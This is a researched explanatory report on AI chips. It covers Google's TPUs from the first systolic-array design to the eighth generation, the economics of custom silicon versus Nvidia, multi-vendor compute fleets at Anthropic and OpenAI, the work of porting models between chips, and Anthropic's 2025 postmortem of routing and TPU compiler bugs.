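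When multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, an array of the same size cuts the number of reads by a factor of *n*. It needs 2*n*² reads, while a processor that fetches every number afresh needs 2*n*³. For the TPU's 256-by-256 grid, that means about 131,000 reads instead of 34 million. The advantage over a real CPU or GPU is smaller, because those chips keep recent data in small, fast memories close to the arithmetic units. But those memories, and the circuits that manage them, also take up space and use energy.

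An array is only this efficient when the matrices fill it. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, a 256-by-256 array processes a 600-by-600 matrix as nine tiles in 18 microseconds, and about 39% of the cells' work is wasted on the empty parts of those tiles. A 512-by-512 array needs only four tiles, but each takes four times as long to load, so the total rises to 32 microseconds. In their simulations, a bigger array made none of Google's programs faster.

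### The 2017 comparison

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google was running in the same data centres, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. They used six of Google's neural networks, which represented 95% of its inference demand. Two were simple networks in which every value in one layer feeds every value in the next. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as sentences one step at a time, and two were convolutional networks, which suit images. One convolutional network came from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go.

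| Speed relative to the CPU, per die | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network 0 | 2.5× | 41× |
| Simple network 1 | 0.3× | 18.5× |
| LSTM 0 | 0.4× | 3.5× |
| LSTM 1 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Convolutional network 0 | 1.6× | 40.3× |
| Convolutional network 1 | 2.7× | 71× |
| Average, weighted by Google's use | 1.9× | 29.2× |

The TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU on the weighted average, but the speedup ranged from 60-fold on one simple network to none on one of the LSTMs. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server, or 25 to 29 times as much if the host processors' power is excluded.

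Much of the TPU's lead came from Google's limit on response times. For one of the simple networks, the developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. A GPU works best on large batches of requests, but waiting for a batch to fill and finish takes time, so the K80 reached only 37% of its maximum throughput within the limit, while the TPU reached 80%. Without the limit, the TPU would have been about 7.7 times as fast as the K80 on this network, instead of 16.7 times.

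The comparison also favoured the TPU in other ways. Google's staff had built the chip and chose the tests. The TPU calculated with 8-bit integers while the K80 used floating-point numbers, and an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Google also turned off the K80's faster clock setting because it would have required more power and cooling per server, and this lowered the card's peak performance by about a third. Correcting for the clock setting alone would leave most of the gap, but the number format probably explains a good part of it.

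The TPU's weakness was slow memory. It read weights at only 34 GB per second, so it had to use each one-byte weight in about 1,350 multiplications to keep the array busy. One of the simple networks ran in batches of 200 requests, so the chip did 200 multiplications and 200 additions for every byte of weights it read. At 34 GB per second, that limits the chip to 13.6 trillion operations per second, and Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion. Across the six networks, the TPU averaged 23% of its peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast on Google's mix of work, including communication with the host.

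### From the first chip to Ironwood

Google's published specifications show how the chip developed after that. The peak speeds in the table are for dense 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the first TPU could not do.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit peak (trillion/s) | Memory (GB) | Most chips in one linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | none | 8 | none |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 256 |
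| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 95 | 8,960 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | 918 | 32 | 256 |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 9,216 |

Peak speed rose 50-fold in the eight years from v2 to Ironwood, or about 63% a year, well above the 36% trend for AI chips in general, partly because Google was catching up. In the SemiAnalysis report *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) argue that Google held back on peak speed for years because it cared more about reliability and because the systems that choose its search results and adverts need relatively little arithmetic for each byte of data. Google also had little reason to advertise high figures for a chip it mostly used itself. After language models became Google's main concern, Trillium came close to the H100's speed two years after that chip, and Ironwood came within about 10%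 of Blackwell's speed one year after Blackwell.

The TPU became much more general over time. The second version could train models as well as run them, which required floating-point arithmetic and fast links between chips. Later TPUs gained SparseCores, separate units for looking up scattered entries in very large tables. Recommendation systems constantly need these lookups, which matrix arrays handle badly. The matrix arrays shrank to 128 by 128, then returned to 256 by 256 with Trillium.

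The largest change was in how many TPUs can work together. Each Ironwood chip connects directly to six neighbours in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces are joined. A rack holds a cube of 64 chips, and optical switches connect up to 144 cubes, for a total of 9,216 chips. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 packages about as closely. The switches can also route around a broken cube or divide the system into smaller groups. However, very large groups break down more often, and Patel and colleagues found that Google's supported configurations stopped at 2,048 chips.

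### Two chips in the eighth generation

In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google has to plan hardware years ahead and had expected demand for inference to grow. Each chip can still do both jobs.

The table compares the 8t and 8i with Ironwood and Nvidia's Rubin. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) provides the figures for the 8t and 8i. Their 8-bit speeds are half their 4-bit speeds, assuming that 4-bit numbers double throughput on both chips, as Google states for the 8t. Rubin's memory bandwidth is the 19.2 TB/s that Nvidia listed in late November 2026, not the 22 TB/s it first announced.

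| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit peak (trillion/s) | 4,600 | 6,300 | 5,050 | 17,500 |
| Dense 4-bit peak (trillion/s) | none | 12,600 | 10,100 | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 192 | 216 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| Most chips in one linked group | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 | 72 |

The training chip, the 8t, can do more arithmetic, and the inference chip, the 8i, has more memory, which fits the different limits on the two jobs. The 8t can do about 1.6 times as many operations as the 8i for each byte it can read from memory. The 8i also has 384 MB of very fast on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood, to hold more of the data a model stores for each conversation. One chip's 384 MB is far smaller than a large language model, but a full group of 1,152 chips has about 440 GB.

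The two chips also use different networks. Training mostly involves communication between neighbours, which suits a torus. Many recent language models instead send each token to a few specialist parts, called experts, which may be on any chip in the group. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to cross half of each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i's network, Boardfly, links each chip directly to every other chip in its small group and adds long links between groups, so no message needs more than seven hops. A separate unit on the 8i combines results from different cores, which Google says cuts the delay of that step by up to a factor of five.

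Google advertises a full group of 8t chips as having nearly three times the computing power of a full group of Ironwood chips, at 121 quintillion operations per second versus 42.5 quintillion. However, the 8t figure is for 4-bit numbers and the Ironwood figure is for 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers for both, the 8t group is about 1.4 times as fast, so most of the advertised increase comes from the shorter format, much as it did with Nvidia's headline figures.

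In November 2026 Google added two more systems, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for agents that handle long documents, and the 8tx uses the 8t's silicon for confidential inference. The 8i Max should reach about 20,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is 58% of Rubin's dense speed. Tom's Hardware suggests this means the gap to Nvidia is closing, but the 8i Max needs two chips to reach that speed. On a single chip, the gap has widened since Ironwood, as the 8t has 36% of Rubin's 8-bit speed.

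ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google designed separate chips for training and inference partly to avoid dark silicon, circuits that take up area and power but sit idle during a given job. Separate designs are worthwhile only when each job needs enough chips to justify the cost of its own design.

### When a custom design pays

A chip costs a lot to design and comparatively little to copy. Suppose a design costs $1 billion, including the software, and each finished chip saves the company $10,000 compared with buying a merchant chip that does the same work. The company then breaks even after

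$1,000,000,000 / $10,000 = 100,000 chips.

A company that needs 20,000 chips would lose $800 million, and one that needs a million would save $9 billion. These figures are illustrative, but they show why custom AI chips come mainly from companies with enormous data centres, or from suppliers that can spread the cost over many customers.

The calculation leaves out the time it takes to develop the custom chip. If the $10,000 is the difference between a $30,000 merchant chip and a $20,000 custom chip of equal speed, that saving may disappear before the custom chip is ready. At 36% a year, merchant chips become 1.36³ ≈ 2.5 times as fast in three years. If their price stays the same, $30,000 then buys the speed of 2.5 of today's chips, or about $12,000 for the speed of one. The custom chip now costs $8,000 more than merchant hardware of equal speed, so no production volume will recover the design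 cost.

The designers therefore have to aim to beat the merchant chips that will be available when their own is finished. If merchant chips improve at 36% a year, a chip four times as fast as today's would be only 1.6 times as fast as its rivals after three years, and would lose that lead about 18 months later. Finishing sooner helps a great deal, because over the 15 months that the first TPU took, a rival would get only about 1.5 times faster.

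Even a 2.5-fold target may be too low. Nvidia's 8-bit speed rose 8.8-fold from the H100 to Rubin, which is equivalent to a fivefold gain in three years. A designer who in 2022 had planned for the long-term trend would have fallen well behind.

Google still saves money with its TPUs mainly because of Nvidia's markup, which Patel and colleagues put at about four times Nvidia's costs. Google also pays a margin to the chip company Broadcom, but that margin is smaller and applies to less of the system. Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood TPU costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia Blackwell, which more than makes up for Ironwood's slightly lower peak performance.

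Google's profit reduces the TPU's cost advantage for outside customers. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, rents each TPU for $1.60 per hour and pays 52% less for useful training computation than it would on Nvidia's GB300, an upgraded Blackwell system. This assumes that Anthropic uses 40% of the TPU's peak performance but only 30% of the GB300's. The saving would fall to about 36% if utilisation were equal, and to zero if Anthropic used only 19% of the TPU's peak and still used 30% of the GB300's.

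The assumption of higher utilisation has some basis. Patel and colleagues report that even tests designed for maximum speed reached only about 80% of the advertised peak on the H100's generation and somewhat over 70% on Blackwell, because the chips can't draw enough power to sustain their highest clock speed. In a later test of inference, SemiAnalysis measured up to 50% more performance per dollar from Ironwood than from Nvidia's B200 and B300. In the best case, then, the same work costs a third less on Ironwood, which is close to the saving at equal utilisation.

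### Arguments about specialisation

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth give a broader economic explanation in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). For decades, sales of general-purpose processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. As progress slowed, switching to specialised chips became worthwhile for large users, which left fewer buyers to fund the next generation of general-purpose processors. According to figures they cite, the annual improvement in processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 2000–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. During a three-year project to build a specialised chip, the general-purpose processors it competes with would improve 3.2-fold at the first rate and 1.3-fold at the second.

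Thompson and Spanuth's account fits the first TPU well. Google had an enormous amount of one kind of work, and the CPU it would otherwise have used was improving slowly. The account fits the later competition with Nvidia less well, because GPUs were also specialised compared with CPUs, and the growth of AI gave them the same cycle of sales and investment that CPUs once had. Thompson and Spanuth also expected large users to move into a "fast lane" while others stayed behind with slower general-purpose chips. Renting has narrowed that divide, since a company that could never afford to design a TPU can now rent one by the hour.

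John Hennessy and David Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), which grew out of their 2018 lecture, argues that a chip designed for one field can do more work in parallel, manage its memory better, use numbers with fewer bits and take advantage of programming languages written for that field. The TPU, one of its main examples, had all of these features, and it had 25 times as many multipliers as the K80 on a much smaller die. Patterson was hardly neutral, since he worked at Google and co-wrote the 2017 paper. But Nvidia has since added matrix units and support for 4-bit numbers to its own chips, which is better evidence for the argument than Google's tests.

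The TPU's lead over Nvidia's chips in peak speed disappeared within ten years, because Nvidia could also use the better way Google had found to arrange the arithmetic. In 2015 the TPU's peak was 33 times that of one die of Nvidia's K80, counting 8-bit integer operations for the TPU and floating-point operations for the K80. By 2025 Google's Ironwood TPU was slightly slower than Nvidia's Blackwell at 8 bits.

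In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argue that the gains from specialisation run out even without competitors. They separated the improvement in specialised chips that better transistors would have given any design from the improvement that came from better design. For Bitcoin-mining chips, which repeat one fixed calculation, most of the improvement came from transistors. There are only so many good ways to arrange a given calculation, so they expected the gains from design to shrink and progress to depend on manufacturing again.

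Trillium looks like a counterexample because, according to Patel and colleagues, it has twice the peak speed of the v5p with a similar area of silicon, the same manufacturing process and considerably less power. Google achieved this by quadrupling the number of cells in each array. But Trillium has only 32 GB of memory, a third of the v5p's, and much less bandwidth than an H100, so some of the gain came from trading memory for arithmetic. Google can't repeat that trade for many generations. The 8t's 1.4-fold gain over Ironwood at 8 bits is also what one would expect if the easy improvements were mostly gone, although a single generation is weak evidence.

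Unlike in Bitcoin mining, the calculations in AI keep changing. In 2016 simple networks made up 61% of the first TPU's work, LSTMs 29% and convolutional networks 5%. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, were first published in 2017. The TPU remained useful because transformers also consist largely of matrix multiplications, but they differ in their other demands, so Google added more memory, new networks and special units. Each change in the models gives designers something new to optimise, which may postpone the limit that Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe.

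A specialised chip is also at risk when the work it has to do changes. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that TPUs lose efficiency when data does not have the shape their designers assumed. Google's software plans a calculation in advance, which works very well if every input has the same length. When lengths vary, as they do in conversations, the software has to fill the gaps with zeros, prepare several versions of the program or plan again. Google Cloud still rents out Nvidia's GPUs alongside TPUs.

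### From in-house chip to product

Google first let cloud customers rent TPUs in 2018, but for years it designed them mainly for its own work. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the TPU business had nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities, some of which put TPUs in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware names Meta as a recent addition. Google Cloud's sales page *Tensor Processing Units* says the trading firm Citadel Securities runs some of its research 2 to 4 times faster on TPUs at 30% lower cost, but doesn't identify the hardware the TPUs replaced.

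Broadcom has been Google's partner throughout. It helps turn Google's design into a chip that a factory can make, and sells the finished product to Google. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that Google added a second design partner, the Taiwanese company MediaTek, for the eighth generation. A second supplier should help Google bargain over Broadcom's margin.

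Anthropic's orders turned the TPU into a chip that Google's partner Broadcom also sells to other companies. In October 2025 Anthropic and Google confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwoods directly from Broadcom, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, and renting the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion. That is $25,000 per purchased chip, including its share of the rack, and $70,000 per rented chip. At $1.60 an hour, $70,000 rents a chip for five years, including the building, electricity and operation.

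In April 2026, Broadcom agreed to supply Anthropic with another five gigawatts of TPU computing from 2027, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Outside investors are providing much of the money. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that in June Broadcom closed an initial $35 billion in financing for one gigawatt that Anthropic was already installing.

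Broadcom also designs chips with OpenAI and Meta, so it can use the same engineers and much of the same experience for several customers. Its AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

TPUs can save money even for companies that never install one. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30% because TPUs gave it a credible alternative. They think Nvidia would rather invest in such customers than openly lower its prices. It is hard to tell how much of the saving is due to TPUs, because Nvidia has other reasons to invest in OpenAI.

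The eighth generation was only starting to reach customers in late 2026. Google's website still listed all four systems as "coming soon" in November, although Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i. Tan said the 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. On paper, the 8i has less than a third of Rubin's 4-bit speed and less than half its memory bandwidth, so his claim could be true only for particular workloads, or if he was comparing cost or whole systems.

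Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power doubled to about 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful, at 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found that Google already had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. At 800,000 chips a quarter, a chip that cost $1 billion to design and saved $10,000 per unit would pay for itself in less than two weeks.

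## AI developers that run on several makers' chips

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. In July 2026 it also agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). OpenAI, which used to rely on Nvidia alone, is now moving toward using several makers' chips too. A developer with several suppliers can get more chips and negotiate better prices, but its engineers have to make every model run well and give equally good answers on each kind of chip.

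### Anthropic's fleet

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The estimate starts from electrical power. OpenAI had told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of data centre capacity. Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, is large enough that Trainium2 chips probably used about 52% of that power. Epoch AI counts 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Trainium2 and 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips, so the total is

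1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million.

By this calculation, Trainium2 supplied about 45% of Anthropic's computing power. Roughly 700,000 of the chips were at a single campus in Indiana. The split of the rest between Nvidia and Google chips is unknown, but it has little effect on the total. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the total only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million. The total depends much more on the power figure, which a competitor reported in writing to its own investors.

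Anthropic has since signed much larger agreements. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites a count of 14.8 GW of capacity agreed in 11 months, about ten times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The table combines capacities from inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* and Converge Digest with dollar amounts from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes these payments as the companies deliver the capacity, even if it doesn't use that capacity. The SpaceX figure, from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), is a maximum.

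| Supplier | Main chips | Capacity | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with Broadcom | TPU | about 3.5 GW from 2027 | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | Trainium | up to 5 GW | at least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | – | at least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | over 300 MW at the first site | up to $120.5 billion |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | up to 2 GW | – |

Broadcom's chief executive put the TPU agreement at five gigawatts, so the capacities are approximate. The spending can't be divided exactly by chip type either, because Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia's GPUs. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's compute commitments came to $895.4 billion in the amended filing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

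When it announced the TPU agreement in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that using a mix of chips lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best, and gives customers better performance and more resilience. In the filing, it also cited lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier. Forlini describes the software that makes this possible, an "orchestration layer" that took years to build and decides which work goes to which chips.

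Dependence is a concern for Anthropic because its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could put their own needs for computing power first. The scarcity of computing power is probably at least as important a reason for using several makers' chips as any of the stated ones. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and went from an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before to a loss of $567 million. A company in that position benefits from being able to use whatever chips are available.

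A mixed fleet is also harder to run for research than for serving customers. A finished model repeats the same calculations billions of times, so engineers can tune it once for each chip, but researchers keep changing the calculations, which can require new tuning. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

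### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, designs Trainium chips for Amazon's data centres. Customers use them for both training and inference. According to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Trainium2 trails Nvidia's chips in many respects but offers cheap memory bandwidth, and Anthropic had a large part in its design.

Trainium2's bandwidth is cheap mainly because the chip itself is cheap. It has nearly 90% of an H100's bandwidth and costs Amazon less than a fifth of what an H100 sold for, so Amazon gets over four times as much bandwidth per dollar. Anthropic pays more than Amazon's cost, so its advantage is smaller. Cheap bandwidth helps with inference and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed.

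Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025 and said it was already developing Trainium4. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) reports that the new generation has over four times the computing power of the old one and nearly four times the memory bandwidth. Those figures compare Amazon's largest linked servers, which grew from 64 chips to 144. A single Trainium3 is about 1.9 times as fast as a Trainium2 and has 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. The table uses the makers' published figures and includes the AMD and Microsoft chips discussed below.

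| Chip | Year | Dense 8-bit peak (trillion/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 2024 | 1,299 | 96 | 2.9 |
| Trainium3 | 2025 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 5,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 20,000 | 432 | 19.6 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 5,000 | 216 | 7.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 288 | 19.2 |

Trainium3 has a seventh of Rubin's 8-bit speed but about 1.8 times as much bandwidth per operation. Amazon evidently prefers many cheap chips to a few fast ones. This works as long as the links between the chips are fast enough and there is enough power and space for all the chips.

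Amazon also gave Anthropic access to the instruction set of its Trainium2 chip, the list of basic commands that the chip's circuits carry out. Nvidia tries to keep the details of its own instruction set hidden, so Anthropic hired engineers who could reverse-engineer it. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown called this "really annoying" in Semafor's *Amazon's Trainium chips to be tested by Anthropic*, and named access to Trainium2's instruction set as a key benefit of switching.

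### OpenAI's move from Nvidia alone

OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and nearly all of it came from Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, based on the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing was similar, at 1.64 million.

Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but ended the year with about 68% as much computing power as OpenAI. Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's spending for the year would also look low relative to its year-end capacity if much of that capacity arrived late in the year.

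OpenAI began to diversify on a large scale in October 2025, when it agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD's GPUs, starting with the MI450 series. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. In January 2026, OpenAI ordered 750 MW of systems from Cerebras, whose chips are as large as a whole silicon wafer and generate responses unusually quickly. A month later, it agreed to use about 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips.

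OpenAI has also developed its own chip with Broadcom. In October 2025 the companies announced that they would deploy 10 GW of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029, and in September 2026 Broadcom said the chip had begun shipping. *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, a Chinese-language report by 鲍, says the chip is called Jalapeno and that the companies designed it for inference. Inference makes sense for a first chip because it is a steadier workload than training, and because OpenAI can send users' requests to its Nvidia systems if the chip performs poorly.

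Anthropic started designing chips much later than OpenAI. In August 2026 it hired Amir Salek, who had started Google's custom chip business in 2013 and led the first seven generations of the TPU, to build a design team. 鲍 also reports Anthropic's first order with Fractile, a British chip start-up, worth about $250 million, and plans to design hardware with Samsung. According to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*, Anthropic is using Claude to help design the chip. If AI shortens the work, merchant chips will have less time to improve before Anthropic's own chip is ready.

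### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft and Meta show how easily a custom-chip programme can fall behind schedule. Microsoft announced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023. It planned to mass-produce the successor, code-named Braga, in 2025, but The Information reported in June 2025 that design changes and staff turnover had delayed it by at least six months. Microsoft released the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026. Its specified 8-bit speed roughly matches that of Nvidia's Blackwell, which was by then over a year old and soon to be replaced by Rubin.

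In 2022 Meta cancelled an inference chip from its MTIA programme (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) after a small trial went badly, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. A later MTIA chip went into service running the systems that choose posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram. These systems suit a custom chip because they are enormous and do much the same work every day. They may use about half of Meta's AI computing power. Even so, Epoch AI describes MTIA's volumes in 2025 as relatively low.

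Meta has relied far more on AMD as its second supplier. At the end of 2025, it owned AMD GPUs with the computing power of about 460,000 Nvidia H100s, a fifth of its total computing power excluding its own MTIA chips.

### What it takes to move a model

Developers write a model in a framework, usually PyTorch or Google's JAX. The framework lets them write "multiply these two matrices" without saying which chip should do it or how. Moving a small model to another chip may require changing only a few lines of framework code.

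A compiler then translates the description into the chip's own instructions. It determines where each number goes in memory, what order the steps run in and which steps to combine. Google's compiler is XLA and Amazon's is Neuron. A compiler handles common calculations well, but it may produce slow or occasionally wrong code for new ones.

Engineers write kernels for the steps that take the most time. These are short routines that they tune by hand for one kind of chip, and much of the skill is in reducing how often the chip reads and writes memory. Suppose a model has to scale a 1 GB grid of numbers, add a constant, and set negative results to zero. Three separate kernels would each read and write the whole grid, moving 6 GB, which takes about 1.8 milliseconds on an H100. A single kernel that does all three steps while the numbers are on the chip moves 2 GB and takes 0.6 milliseconds. The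 best kernel depends on how much fast memory the chip has and on the size of its matrix units, so engineers moving to a new chip have to redo much of this work. They also have to use a different language, such as CUDA for Nvidia, Pallas for TPUs or NKI for Trainium.

The new chip may also give slightly different answers, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the steps. A common 16-bit format, bf16, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, as does adding a second 1, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Chips that split a long sum in different ways routinely produce different totals for this reason. The differences are usually harmless, but they make it hard to tell whether a small change in a model's output comes from rounding or a fault.

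Large models also have to run on many chips, and the best way to divide them depends on the hardware. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 GB of memory, so it needs at least 11 Trainium2 chips but only four MI355Xs. Nvidia's racks and Google's grids of TPUs also suit different patterns of communication between chips, so engineers who move a model between them usually have to divide it differently and rewrite the communication code.

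### How CUDA ties users to Nvidia

CUDA is a software platform that Nvidia released in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. It includes a programming language based on C++, a compiler, and large libraries of prewritten kernels for common tasks. It officially supports only Nvidia's hardware. Most developers never write CUDA code themselves, but PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries for them.

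Customers can switch away from Nvidia, but nearly two decades of accumulated work tie them to its chips. Nvidia retunes its libraries for every new chip, so existing programs run faster with little effort from their owners. Researchers usually publish new techniques with kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, because those are the chips they have. Open-source projects test on Nvidia first for the same reason, and more engineers know CUDA than any of its rivals.

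AMD has tried to make it easy to move software from Nvidia's chips to its own. The programming interface of its ROCm platform copies CUDA's functions almost name for name, so a tool can translate much of a program automatically. But even one missing function can hurt performance. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) gives an example from its tests of how well chips serve AI agents. A chip that serves many long conversations runs out of fast memory, so it helps to move some of the stored data to the server's ordinary memory and fetch it back later. Until version 7.14, ROCm lacked a function for moving many pieces of data in one batch, so the popular open-source program vLLM had to move them one at a time on AMD's chips, which was very inefficient. On one model, MiniMax M3, all of Nvidia's best results with more than 20 simultaneous sessions relied on moving data to ordinary memory, and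 none of AMD's did.

### The faults of August 2025

Running several kinds of chip can also make a service less reliable. In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The following month, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults.

The first problem was unrelated to the mix of chips. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

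The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. The configuration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third fault involved the XLA compiler and the rounding of numbers. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks among the likelier ones. Anthropic's code did this with 16-bit numbers, but the part of the TPU that ran it works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler converted some of the steps to save time. As a result, different steps ranked different tokens as the most likely. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.4010, it rounds to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.4010 and the next compares it with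 the rounded value, the top token falls below the cut-off and is excluded.

Anthropic had noticed such disappearances in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to solve the problem properly and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the TPU code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and models. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. The company switched to an exact method and did more of the work in 32 bits, which was slightly less efficient.

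A company that used only TPUs could also have had both TPU faults, and one that used only Nvidia chips would have had other bugs. Using several makers' chips did make the problem harder to find, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and together they looked like random decline. It also adds routine work, since Anthropic has to check every change to its systems on every platform. The routing error is the only fault with a published share of affected requests, so it is unknown how much of the damage the TPU faults caused.

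### Whether the tie to Nvidia is loosening

The best public evidence is a benchmark by Quilici and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They recorded 393 of their company's Claude Code sessions and replayed them on Nvidia and AMD chips, using open models in place of Claude. By August 2026, the results varied greatly between models.

| Model | AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | close to the B200 in work per dollar, slightly behind after 21 August |
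| Kimi K3 | ahead of Nvidia's GB300 rack per dollar for some response times, with AMD's own software |
| GLM 5.3 | up to 5 times worse value at high speed with open-source software, but ahead in part of the range with AMD's own |
| Qwen3.5 | over 20 times slower at one speed setting |
| MiniMax M3 | far behind |

The hardware was the same in every row, so a gap that ranges from 20-fold to nothing must come mostly from software. For GLM at 150 tokens per second per user, Quilici and colleagues calculated that Nvidia would be cheaper even if AMD gave its chips away, because the customer would still have to pay for buildings and electricity. AMD's own serving software, ATOM, performs much better than the open-source programs, but it lacks so many features that most AI laboratories do not want to use it in production.

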